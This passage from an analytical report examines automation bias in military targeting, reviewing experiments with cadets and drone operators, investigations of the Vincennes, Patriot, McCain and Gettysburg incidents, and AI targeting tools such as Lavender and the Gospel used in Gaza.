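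As the system improves, finding each error takes more effort. If each check takes five minutes, an operator will spend about 100 minutes for every error found when one recommendation in 20 is wrong, and nearly 17 hours when one in 200 is wrong. The operator does this work and faces any complaints about delay, while the people in the building suffer if an error is missed. Skipping checks may therefore be a sensible response to the incentives, even for an operator who doesn't particularly trust the machine.

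A recommendation can also affect how people see the evidence. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. An operator who sincerely tells investigators about seeing confirmation on the screen may therefore be mistaken.

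These causes differ, so they may need different remedies. Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a single fault in the person and so leads organisations to favour training and new procedures that address only some of the causes. Training on automation bias might help someone who has never thought about the machine's errors, but it would not give more time to someone with 40 targets to review.

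### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who took part in an experiment in May 2025, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shapes of their wings and tails, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After answering, they usually received advice and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", whether the adviser had gone through extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

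The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched an estimated 8.3% of their answers to match it, and members of the public switched 18.2%. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, do not overlap. Kahn and colleagues also give lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, but those are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

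Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets more careful. That is possible, but the groups also differed in other ways. In practice rounds with no time limit, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but in that analysis neither factor predicted who would make the error. The public also took the survey three years before the cadets, and fewer than half of the invited cadets finished it. The evidence that these cadets made fewer errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that their training was the reason.

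The cadets paid attention to how the researchers described the adviser. They switched answers in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. Whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference to the cadets. In real life, it is sensible to trust a well-tested system more, but in this experiment the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the description did not indicate how accurate the advice was. An armed force that describes its software as thoroughly tested may therefore make attentive officers more likely to follow a bad recommendation, especially if conditions have changed since the tests.

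Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. This conclusion is doubtful. Only about half of the advice was correct, so these figures would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The researchers probably counted every unchanged answer as a rejection, so that a cadet who was right from the start and heard the AI agree would count as averse to algorithms. The number of rounds supports this explanation, because 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in 44% of them, would produce about 519 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516.

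The same counting method makes automation bias look rarer than it was. If a cadet made a mistake and the AI wrongly confirmed it, the cadet had no reason to switch, so the round did not count as an error caused by the AI. A fairer measure would include only the rounds where the person and the AI disagreed.

The public group came from an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults, built around the same task and reported by Horowitz and Kahn (2023) in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the strongest background. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. If they are right, a short introductory course could make officers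 more trusting before it makes them more careful. But they compared people who already differed in background and did not train anyone. Their measure of knowledge was also crude, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

### Decisions to kill

People deferred to a machine far more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Before a simulated drone mission, the researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One image reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

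The first experiment had 135 participants, who met the robot either in person or on a screen. When the robot disagreed with their identification, they reversed it 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 53.8% of the time. The error rate thus rose from about 28% to 46%, and the increase accounts for roughly two-fifths of the errors after a disagreement. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room.

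In the second experiment, 423 online participants reversed 67.3% of their answers when the robot disagreed. They did so slightly more often with a humanlike robot than with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box, but the rate with the plain machine was still 65.1%. Holbrook and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their finding that people were less likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one, which should have kept accuracy at about 45% or higher, so the decline in the first experiment is safer to cite.

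The participants were mistaken about the robot, but they may not have been unreasonable. They could no longer see the image that would have settled the question, and nobody told them how they or the robot had done on earlier trials. Those who changed their minds had initially been only about 50% confident, and in the second experiment people rated the robot as more capable than themselves at the task. Taking a second opinion in those circumstances is often wise. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show how much of the effect was specific to machines.

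This experiment is a closer model of a forced error than the West Point experiment, though. The designers of the task controlled the quality of the advice and made checking impossible. Participants could avoid the error only by sticking to a faint memory or by refusing to fire whenever they were unsure. They were somewhat inclined to refuse, since they were less willing to change a target from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

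### When people ignore or distrust the machine

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets in Australia film clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The cadets controlled a remote gun and had orders to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. The stranger might be holding an object such as a rifle, a camera or a phone. Labels imitating the output of AI software identified objects correctly, identified them wrongly, or were absent. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions.

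Dobos and colleagues think the cadets trusted their own eyes. The labels also named objects rather than recommending a shot, so a cadet could dismiss a wrong label without overruling any advice. With 81 people watching 12 clips each, the experiment could have missed an effect that was small but would still matter to an army that makes thousands of such decisions.

The four experiments suggest that people go along with a machine most when they cannot check it or are too busy to:

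| Experiment | Who had the advice | What they could check | How often they went along with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, first experiment | 40 students | Accurate gauges and map, while busy with a joystick | 65% of wrong instructions |
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | 135 adults | Nothing but their memory | 58% of disagreements, right or wrong |
| Kahn and colleagues | 702 young members of the public | The aircraft's visible features | 18% of rounds with wrong advice |
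| Kahn and colleagues | 236 West Point cadets | The aircraft's visible features | 8% of rounds with wrong advice |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian officer cadets | A direct view of the person | No detectable effect |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because in some of the West Point rounds with wrong advice, the AI had only repeated the person's own mistake. The tasks and participants also differed, so the experiments show a pattern but do not test the explanation for it. The pattern still fits the research on attention, and it is relevant to targeting software because an officer who approves targets from a score and a map is closer to Holbrook's participants than to the Australian cadets, who could see the rifle.

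The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, found that participants distrusted AI. It used a close replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

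Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have repeated the fear of rubber-stamping so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. This is a fair complaint, and 2,015 military personnel are a much better sample than undergraduates. But the result he describes is a difference in willingness to approve, not an error rate. If officers approved 60% of the software's bad targets and 70% of the human analysts' bad targets, they would be averse to algorithms and still approve most of the software's mistakes. Measuring automation bias requires recommendations that are known to be wrong and evidence that the officers could have used to find this out.

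The effect of extra detail also has two possible explanations. The detail may have given people good grounds for trusting the software, as the researchers suggest when they say it promoted more thoughtful evaluation, or it may only have made the recommendations more persuasive. If more detail raises approval of correct and incorrect targets alike, it would remove the aversion without making the strikes more accurate. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by attaching equally detailed explanations to correct and incorrect targets.

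### Displays, accountability and training

*Engaging with AI* (2025) could make this distinction because it measured whether people followed an AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Written explanations produced only a slight improvement, which could have been due to chance. Questions from the AI that prompted people to think about the decision produced a statistically significant improvement, and people also relied on the AI more appropriately when they could see its confidence level. These results support the idea that a designer can change the error rate without changing the operators, but they also suggest that merely adding an explanation may achieve little. A confidence score can help only if it is accurate, unlike the 94% match score in the bakery case.

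Telling people they are accountable may do little to reduce their errors. Mosier and colleagues made some of their pilots accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. It isn't clear whether feeling accountable made these pilots careful or whether careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment with a similar result. Reminding people that the final decision was theirs didn't help, but showing them several separate ratings of a candidate instead of one overall score did.

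These results weaken the argument that an armed force can prevent errors by stating in its procedures that a human is responsible for every strike. Such a rule determines who will face questions afterwards, but these experiments show little sign that it helps the human notice a wrong target. Training worked somewhat better. The lesson in Skitka's second experiment reduced errors of commission by about a third, but the students who received it still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions.

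People and machines together can also do much better than people alone. BrainFacts describes an experiment in which 40 clinicians checked MRI scans for torn knee ligaments. With help from an AI, their error rate fell from 12.8% to 3.6%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. The AI thus introduced errors in fewer than two readings in 100 but reduced the total by about nine in 100, so a hospital that rejected it because of automation bias would have harmed its patients.

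An armed force could make the same case for targeting software if it had the figures. Researchers could compare the clinicians' answers with a known diagnosis. But after a strike, the force often has only its own assessment of who was in the building, and it seldom learns which of the targets an operator rejected were correct.

### Conditions missing from the experiments

None of the participants could kill anyone or lose their career. Real stakes might make officers more cautious, as the Israeli results for heavy collateral damage suggest. But they could also make it safer for an officer to follow an approved system than to overrule it and let a real attacker through. Participants also knew that researchers were watching, so they may have checked more carefully than they would at the end of an ordinary shift.

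The sessions were short. The students in Skitka's study spent just over an hour on their eight flights, not counting the break, and the typical cadet finished the West Point survey in 12 minutes. A person may check the first ten recommendations carefully but stop checking by the three-hundredth, and an experiment with ten rounds would miss that change. The advice in the West Point and drone experiments was also wrong about half the time. Militaries would soon stop using targeting software that was wrong so often, and the research on rare failures suggests that operators would watch a more reliable system less closely.

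No superior officer complained about slow approvals, either. Kahn and colleagues accept that if standing procedures told personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warranted, the senior officers behind the procedures, rather than an operator's bias, would have caused the error. They suggest studying this with experiments on teams. Such an experiment could have a commander press for speed in half of the teams, which would come much closer to testing for forced errors than comparing individuals' attitudes.

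The experiments also had no enemy creating misleading data. Researchers chose the wrong recommendations at random or in advance, so a low average error rate in an experiment is weak evidence that errors would stay rare under deliberate deception.

The cadet and drone experiments also didn't test advisers like modern language models, which can argue for a recommendation and answer objections. Their advisers gave only a verdict or a few stock phrases. Armies are already trying out language models. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes how the US Army's Command and General Staff College used large language models in a wargame to try to make a staff's analysis faster, deeper and more rigorous. To learn how often officers accept a model's mistakes, researchers would have to plant some in its output and count how many the staff found.

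Even a realistic simulation would need to vary the time allowed for checking. The longest deadline at West Point was 10 seconds. Holbrook's participants had no time limit, but the picture they looked at no longer contained the answer. Neither experiment can show how many officers would have found the bakery if given five minutes instead of 20 seconds.

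## Accident investigations from the Vincennes to the Gettysburg

Accidents involve conditions that the experiments left out, such as real danger, long shifts and faulty equipment. But nobody can rerun an accident with a better display, so it is harder to tell how much the design contributed. Four American accidents between 1988 and 2024 left enough evidence to try to judge the design's contribution.

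### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 fighter descending towards them, but the airliner was climbing on its normal route.

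The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles so that a crew can follow and attack many targets at once. Aegis recorded what it tracked and most of the buttons that operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared these recordings with the crew's testimony in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Distances in this table are in nautical miles:

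| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet, sending a code of the kind airliners use | An operator marks the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military code linked to Iranian F-14s, and another operator tags the aircraft as an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The captain's air-defence adviser proposes to fire at 20 miles; another officer suggests it may be an airliner |
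| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet | An operator calls out that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | The captain turns the firing key |

Accounts differ over whether Aegis mislabelled the airliner or the crew misread correct data. The second is closer to the truth, but not all of the data were correct. The crew, not Aegis, was responsible for identifying types of aircraft. The identification supervisor labelled the airliner an F-14 after using a separate panel to query its transponder, a radio that replies with a code. The panel showed a code that Iranian F-14s were known to use, but the airliner never sent it.

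The supervisor had set the panel to listen at the distance of the Bandar Abbas airfield, and the setting did not follow the aircraft unless somebody moved it by hand. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that day, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. If so, the supervisor read a real code correctly but attached it to the wrong aircraft. After his colleague entered the tag, the large screen in the control room labelled the airliner an F-14.

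The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The large screens could not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a small numeric display at their own consoles. The operator who called out that the aircraft was descending had rising numbers on his display. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, concluded that the operator could not have been reading them. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously reject information that does not fit.

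Ding discusses two other explanations in *Machine Failing*. The crew may have mistaken the falling distance for a falling altitude, or they may have made the track-number mistake that Hew describes and looked up an American aircraft far to the south-east. The recordings give the second explanation some support. Two operators remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet and a speed of 445 or 450 knots. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots, but the American aircraft was flying at 448, and an operator called up its details for five seconds shortly before the captain fired.

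That covers only one operator, though, and Aegis did not record what the captain and his two chief advisers called up. The men who remembered 7,800 feet may instead have been remembering the wreck, which fell through that height after the missiles hit.

The captain's air-defence adviser could have found out whether the aircraft was descending by glancing at the numbers on his own console, but he passed on the report of a descent unchecked. Captain Will Rogers had set his screen to follow the gunboats, and he had less than a minute to make the final decision. Crist thought the report may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an unidentified aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship.

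Earlier decisions had made the crew more ready to see an enemy. The task force's orders required them to mark every aircraft leaving Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", a rule that Crist later moved to correct. Intelligence reports had warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. A sailor looked for the flight in the airline timetable but missed it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark control room, a time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure. The officer coordinating air defence had learned the job only by doing it. For about a minute before the captain fired, the computer kept prompting this officer to select a weapon, and the officer pressed the wrong button five times.

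The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, judged that the aircraft was no threat because of its course, the F-14's limited use against ships, the absence of military radar signals, and past experience. Two of his crew thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca and say they told an officer, who did not remember hearing this. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, Carlson learned minutes after the crash that his electronics specialists had correctly identified the commercial transponder signal. Another frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, never picked up the aircraft on radar.

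This resembles a substitution test, but an unfair one, because the Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was passing it rather than flying straight at it. Still, the crew of the Sides reached the right answer from much the same signals.

Carlson blamed the Vincennes' aggressiveness. He wrote that restraint was not the ship's strong point, and *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* in the Los Angeles Times reports that it had earned the nickname "Robo Cruiser". Fogarty found that the gunboats had fired first, at the Vincennes' helicopter, but that the ship had entered Iranian waters during the gunfight. If Rogers could have avoided the fight, he helped create the time pressure that later counted in his favour.

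### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot is an Army system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. He is an Army psychologist who had by then worked on the system, on and off, for more than 35 years.

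The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, and its software handled anything unusual or ambiguous badly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War they needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage each step. After the war the Army was very pleased with the system, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then assigned less experienced people to the crews and gave them less training.

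Hawley warned against this course in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect. After the 2003 shootdowns, a lead technical investigator told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, Patriot's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire in self-defence, which the rules allowed. They fired and killed both airmen. Ding reports that testers had already found that Patriot could confuse aircraft with anti-radiation missiles. The Army had neither corrected the fault nor covered it in training. Patriot's equipment for telling friend from foe had also performed badly in exercises. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery without hurting anyone.

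Commanders now wanted a second look before each shot, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. About a week after the F-16 incident, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Under the new precaution, that order was enough to fire a missile, because the software would launch as soon as a launcher was ready. The director meant only to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. With no ballistic missile to hit, the missile that was launched homed in on a Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

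Hawley believes the crews trusted the system, as their training and commanders had encouraged them to do. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence school described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control, because the crew cannot tell when to intervene. He is no longer sure that any amount of training is adequate, since people are very poor at staying alert for rare failures.

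Hawley is not a neutral witness, because the accidents bore out his own warnings. But he gave those warnings 11 years before the accidents, so hindsight bias cannot explain them, and the test results that Ding cites also support them.

### USS John S. McCain, 2017

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly left near Singapore and collided with an oil tanker, the Alnic MC, killing ten sailors. About an hour earlier the destroyer's captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had switched the navigation system to a backup mode. Ding writes that Sanchez had got used to this mode partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions during sea trials. Backup mode removed built-in safeguards and let sailors at different stations take over the steering.

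As traffic grew heavier, the crew tried to keep the steering at one station and move engine control to another. Without realising it, they moved the steering as well, and the helmsman thought the steering had failed. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the crew slowed only one of the two propellers, which pulled the ship further to port and into the tanker's path.

The crew controlled the steering and engines through touch screens, which, unlike levers, do not let a sailor feel a control's position. Sailors told Navy investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and that they ignored fault messages because the displays were hard to interpret. The Navy had modernised the system without consulting its own human factors experts.

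The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the Navy, concluded that the design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision". It also found that the sailors on watch were acutely fatigued, and other investigators found that they had too little training on the system. The Navy had at first blamed the crew and maintained that the software worked properly, which was true in the narrow sense that it carried out the commands it received. Crowe had similarly written in 1988 that Aegis "performed as designed", though he also recommended more human engineering of its displays.

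### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The Gettysburg had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025).

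The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025, with many passages blacked out. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* use it to reconstruct the shootdown. The Gettysburg ran air defence for the carrier's group but had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It took no part in planning that evening's raid on Houthi forces in Yemen. Its equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had failed repeatedly in the weeks before. Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening.

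The Houthis struck back with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, and he called his superiors to express concern. The ship then had to reduce its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble.

By the time the last F/A-18s approached, people on the Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. They had two of the jets marked "unknown" and came to think the first was an anti-ship cruise missile. The identification system should have shown that the jet was friendly, but it was not working, and the team on watch did not know. To anyone who thought it was working, the lack of a friendly reply would have looked like evidence of an enemy. After the Gettysburg fired, someone said over the radio,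 "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the strike group's watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

The Navy's public summary contains little about the equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (people speaking up when they see a mistake), and poor cohesion in the group. But a Navy officer told reporters that the identification problem existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. According to TWZ, the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

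Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. This is partly fair, because sailors on board knew that the identification system often failed. But a crew cannot easily allow for a fault in a particular system on a particular night if nobody has told them about it.

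### Decisions made years earlier

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, traces the first three accidents to the way the armed forces buy software. Under the waterfall model, officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its future operators test it near the end. By then it is too late or too expensive to change the basic design. Ding expects this to cause accidents in three ways. The screens may be confusing, users may discover weaknesses the designers did not foresee, and the armed forces may knowingly field a faulty system.

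Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis for its main contractor, RCA, gave Ding an example of the first. Jaffe had served on ships with earlier versions of such equipment, and in the mid-1970s he wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it. Without this indicator, operators in combat had to calculate the change in altitude themselves from two readings taken at different times. Jaffe says the Navy's review of the software requirements was one meeting of a few hours.

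In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, because its computer lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists had already written a correction but did not treat it as urgent, because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long.

Ding tests his theory against two older ones. According to normal accident theory, accidents are inevitable in some systems because the parts interact in ways that nobody can foresee, and one failure spreads too quickly for anyone to stop it. According to high reliability theory, an organisation can prevent such accidents if it has experienced operators, defers to their expertise and learns from its failures. Several explanations may fit the same accident, so Ding looks for evidence that only his theory predicts, such as a known design problem that did not make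 the system more complex and that training could not have solved.

The false missile track in the F/A-18 shootdown fits normal accident theory, because few people would have expected the radars to interfere in that way. The Tornado shootdown does not fit, since testers had already found the fault. High reliability theory can explain some of what happened on the Vincennes, where one officer responsible for weapons was uncomfortable with computers and reportedly covered his screen with sticky notes. It explains the McCain collision less well, because it counts experienced operators' workarounds to official procedures as a strength, but Sanchez's preference for backup mode removed protections against error.

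Ding makes a good case that investigators have paid too little attention to designers. He counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in Fogarty's report, and none to RCA. But he does not show that the waterfall model raises the accident rate. Most American military software was developed using that model, including systems that have never had a serious accident.

His one contrasting case is a tool that scheduled flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. An Air Force software team called Kessel Run had built it with constant feedback from users, and when the number of flights overloaded it, the team had fixes working within 12 hours. This is evidence that close contact with users speeds up repairs. It is much weaker evidence about whether the same approach would prevent mistaken attacks, because the tool only scheduled flights, and did so for 17 days.

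Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied 28 air defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They argue that automation has left operators with a small but impossibly demanding role. Operators are supposed to catch the machine's mistakes, yet they often do not understand how it chooses targets, cannot see enough of the wider situation, and have seconds to think. Bode and Watts also argue that decades of using such systems have led armed forces to gradually accept a weaker form of human control as normal.

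Their description fits the Patriot crews very well but the Vincennes crew less well, because Aegis left both the identification and the decision to fire to people, several of whom had the correct altitude in front of them. The main failure was in how the crew passed information to one another, although a better display could have made that less important.

### Which of the errors were forced

The evidence for the three parts of the definition varies a good deal between the accidents:

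| Error | System made it much more likely | Those in control could have foreseen it | Person had little chance to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes captain fires on the airliner | Plausible | Partly shown | Probably, in the last minute |
| Patriot crew fires on the Tornado | Strong evidence | Proved | Probably |
| Patriot director readies the launchers | Strong evidence | Partly shown | Disputed |
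| McCain crew loses track of the controls | Shown, but not by how much | Strong evidence | Doubtful |
| Gettysburg captain fires on the F/A-18s | Plausible | Strong evidence | Investigators say no |

Only the Tornado shootdown comes close to meeting all three parts, and the evidence for the first part is that the software gave the crew a false classification and very little time, not a measured error rate.

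Nobody knows how many crews would have made the Vincennes crew's mistake with a better display. Crowe recommended putting "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen, where Rogers could have seen that the display contradicted what he was hearing. The indicator Jaffe wanted might have helped less if it had appeared only on individual consoles, since the operator who called out the descent was apparently not looking at his. The Navy could have tested the change by running several crews through the same seven minutes in a simulator, with and without it.

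The Gettysburg's faulty identification system cannot be the whole explanation either. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, and the Navy says the fault was widespread. If most of those ships had it, it rarely led to a shootdown on its own. On the Gettysburg, the network had also failed, the crew had hardly worked with the carrier, and commanders had changed the plan that night.

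The Patriot accidents were preceded by the clearest written warnings. For the Vincennes, Jaffe's account is a recollection from decades later. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending, had gathered evidence on Aegis before the shootdown and found its tests unrealistic. Crews could often predict the timing and direction of simulated attacks. That should have worried the Navy, but it did not warn about altitude displays. The McCain's touch screens violated existing Department of Defense design standards. In the Gettysburg case, the fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment problems and lack of practice.

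Whether investigators judge that a person could have avoided an error depends heavily on the standard they choose. Crowe judged Rogers on what was in his mind at the time and found that he had acted prudently. The Gettysburg's investigators measured Hodges's decision against the "totality of information available" to him and found it wrong. Rogers would have done much worse by that standard, because the correct altitude was on the consoles around him and an officer had told him the aircraft might be an airliner.

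The working definition falls between the two because it depends on what someone in that position could practically have found out. Rogers was commanding a gunfight and had good reason to trust his adviser, so he can fairly claim that the mistake about altitude was forced on him. The adviser cannot, because he could have checked the altitude just by looking down. The McCain's crew had a few minutes to work out who controlled what, on displays they found hard to read, but Sanchez had chosen the backup mode an hour earlier without that pressure. Hodges is the hardest to judge because the investigators thought he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew, but accepted that some of the earlier decisions constraining him were beyond his control.

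### Interested investigators and missing cases

Except for the safety board's work on the McCain, the main official findings come from armed forces investigating themselves. Ding argues that boards of military operators tend to avoid examining the design process because they do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. An armed force may also want to protect its commanders or its reputation. Crowe held Iran principally responsible for the loss of Flight 655 because Iranian gunboats had started the fight and Iran had let an airliner fly into it. The investigators' facts can still be reliable. Fogarty, for example, published data from the Vincennes's recordings that contradicted the crew's accounts.

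Those data also contradicted Crowe's first public statements. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that he described the aircraft as diving, travelling at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal air corridor. All three claims were wrong. Because early official accounts can be wrong, it is too early to classify the latest case, in which an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 in the Middle East on 4 December 2026. The pilot ejected. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that two days later the military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting", which could mean a careless pilot, a faulty identification system or both.

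The cases are also few and all American, and researchers chose them because something went wrong. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft, but the risk to any given friendly aircraft depends on how many the crews tracked. Two shootdowns would be a rate of 2% if they tracked 100 friendly aircraft and 0.02% if they tracked 10,000. The first rate would suggest that the system's design led crews into error, while the second could mean that crews usually caught the system's mistakes.

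To tell these possibilities apart, investigators would need records of crews who faced the same false label or broken equipment and did not fire. The crew of the Sides is a rare example, and it appears in the record only because the Vincennes shot down the aircraft that both ships were tracking. The Gettysburg investigation may contain another. That night the cruiser also targeted a third F/A-18 but never fired at it, and learning what stopped the crew could be as useful as learning why they fired at the other two.

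## AI targeting tools in Gaza and Iran

Investigators of the Vincennes shootdown could check the crew's memories against recordings from Aegis, but no such recordings are public for the AI decision-support systems that Israel has used in Gaza and the United States has used in Iran. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous officers and officials, and the two militaries have published little beyond assurances that humans make the decisions. It is fairly clear how the systems could have led people into error, but much less clear what any particular person saw before approving a strike.

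### Lavender and the Gospel

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. The system scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100, based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point, according to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation.

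Lavender's training data also included some Palestinian civil defence workers. If the army had labelled them as militants, the system would have tended to give high scores to other people like them. That labelling would be a latent condition, because an officer who saw only a name and a score could not have noticed it.

A second system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), marks buildings rather than people. It could generate dozens of targets in a day, according to Common Dreams, and +972 reported that it did so "almost automatically". The Conversation describes a third system, Where's Daddy?, which tracked people on Lavender's list and alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families.

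A forced error in Gaza would be something like approving an attack on a man who was not a militant, or on a house the target had already left. Many of the civilian deaths that occurred there were not errors in this sense. If the man on the list was a militant and the bomb also killed his children, the officer was not mistaken about the target. An army sets a policy on how many bystanders it is willing to kill along with a target, and Abraham calls the Israeli policy permissive. Such a policy may be unlawful, but a better display would not correct it.

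### The arithmetic of a 20-second check

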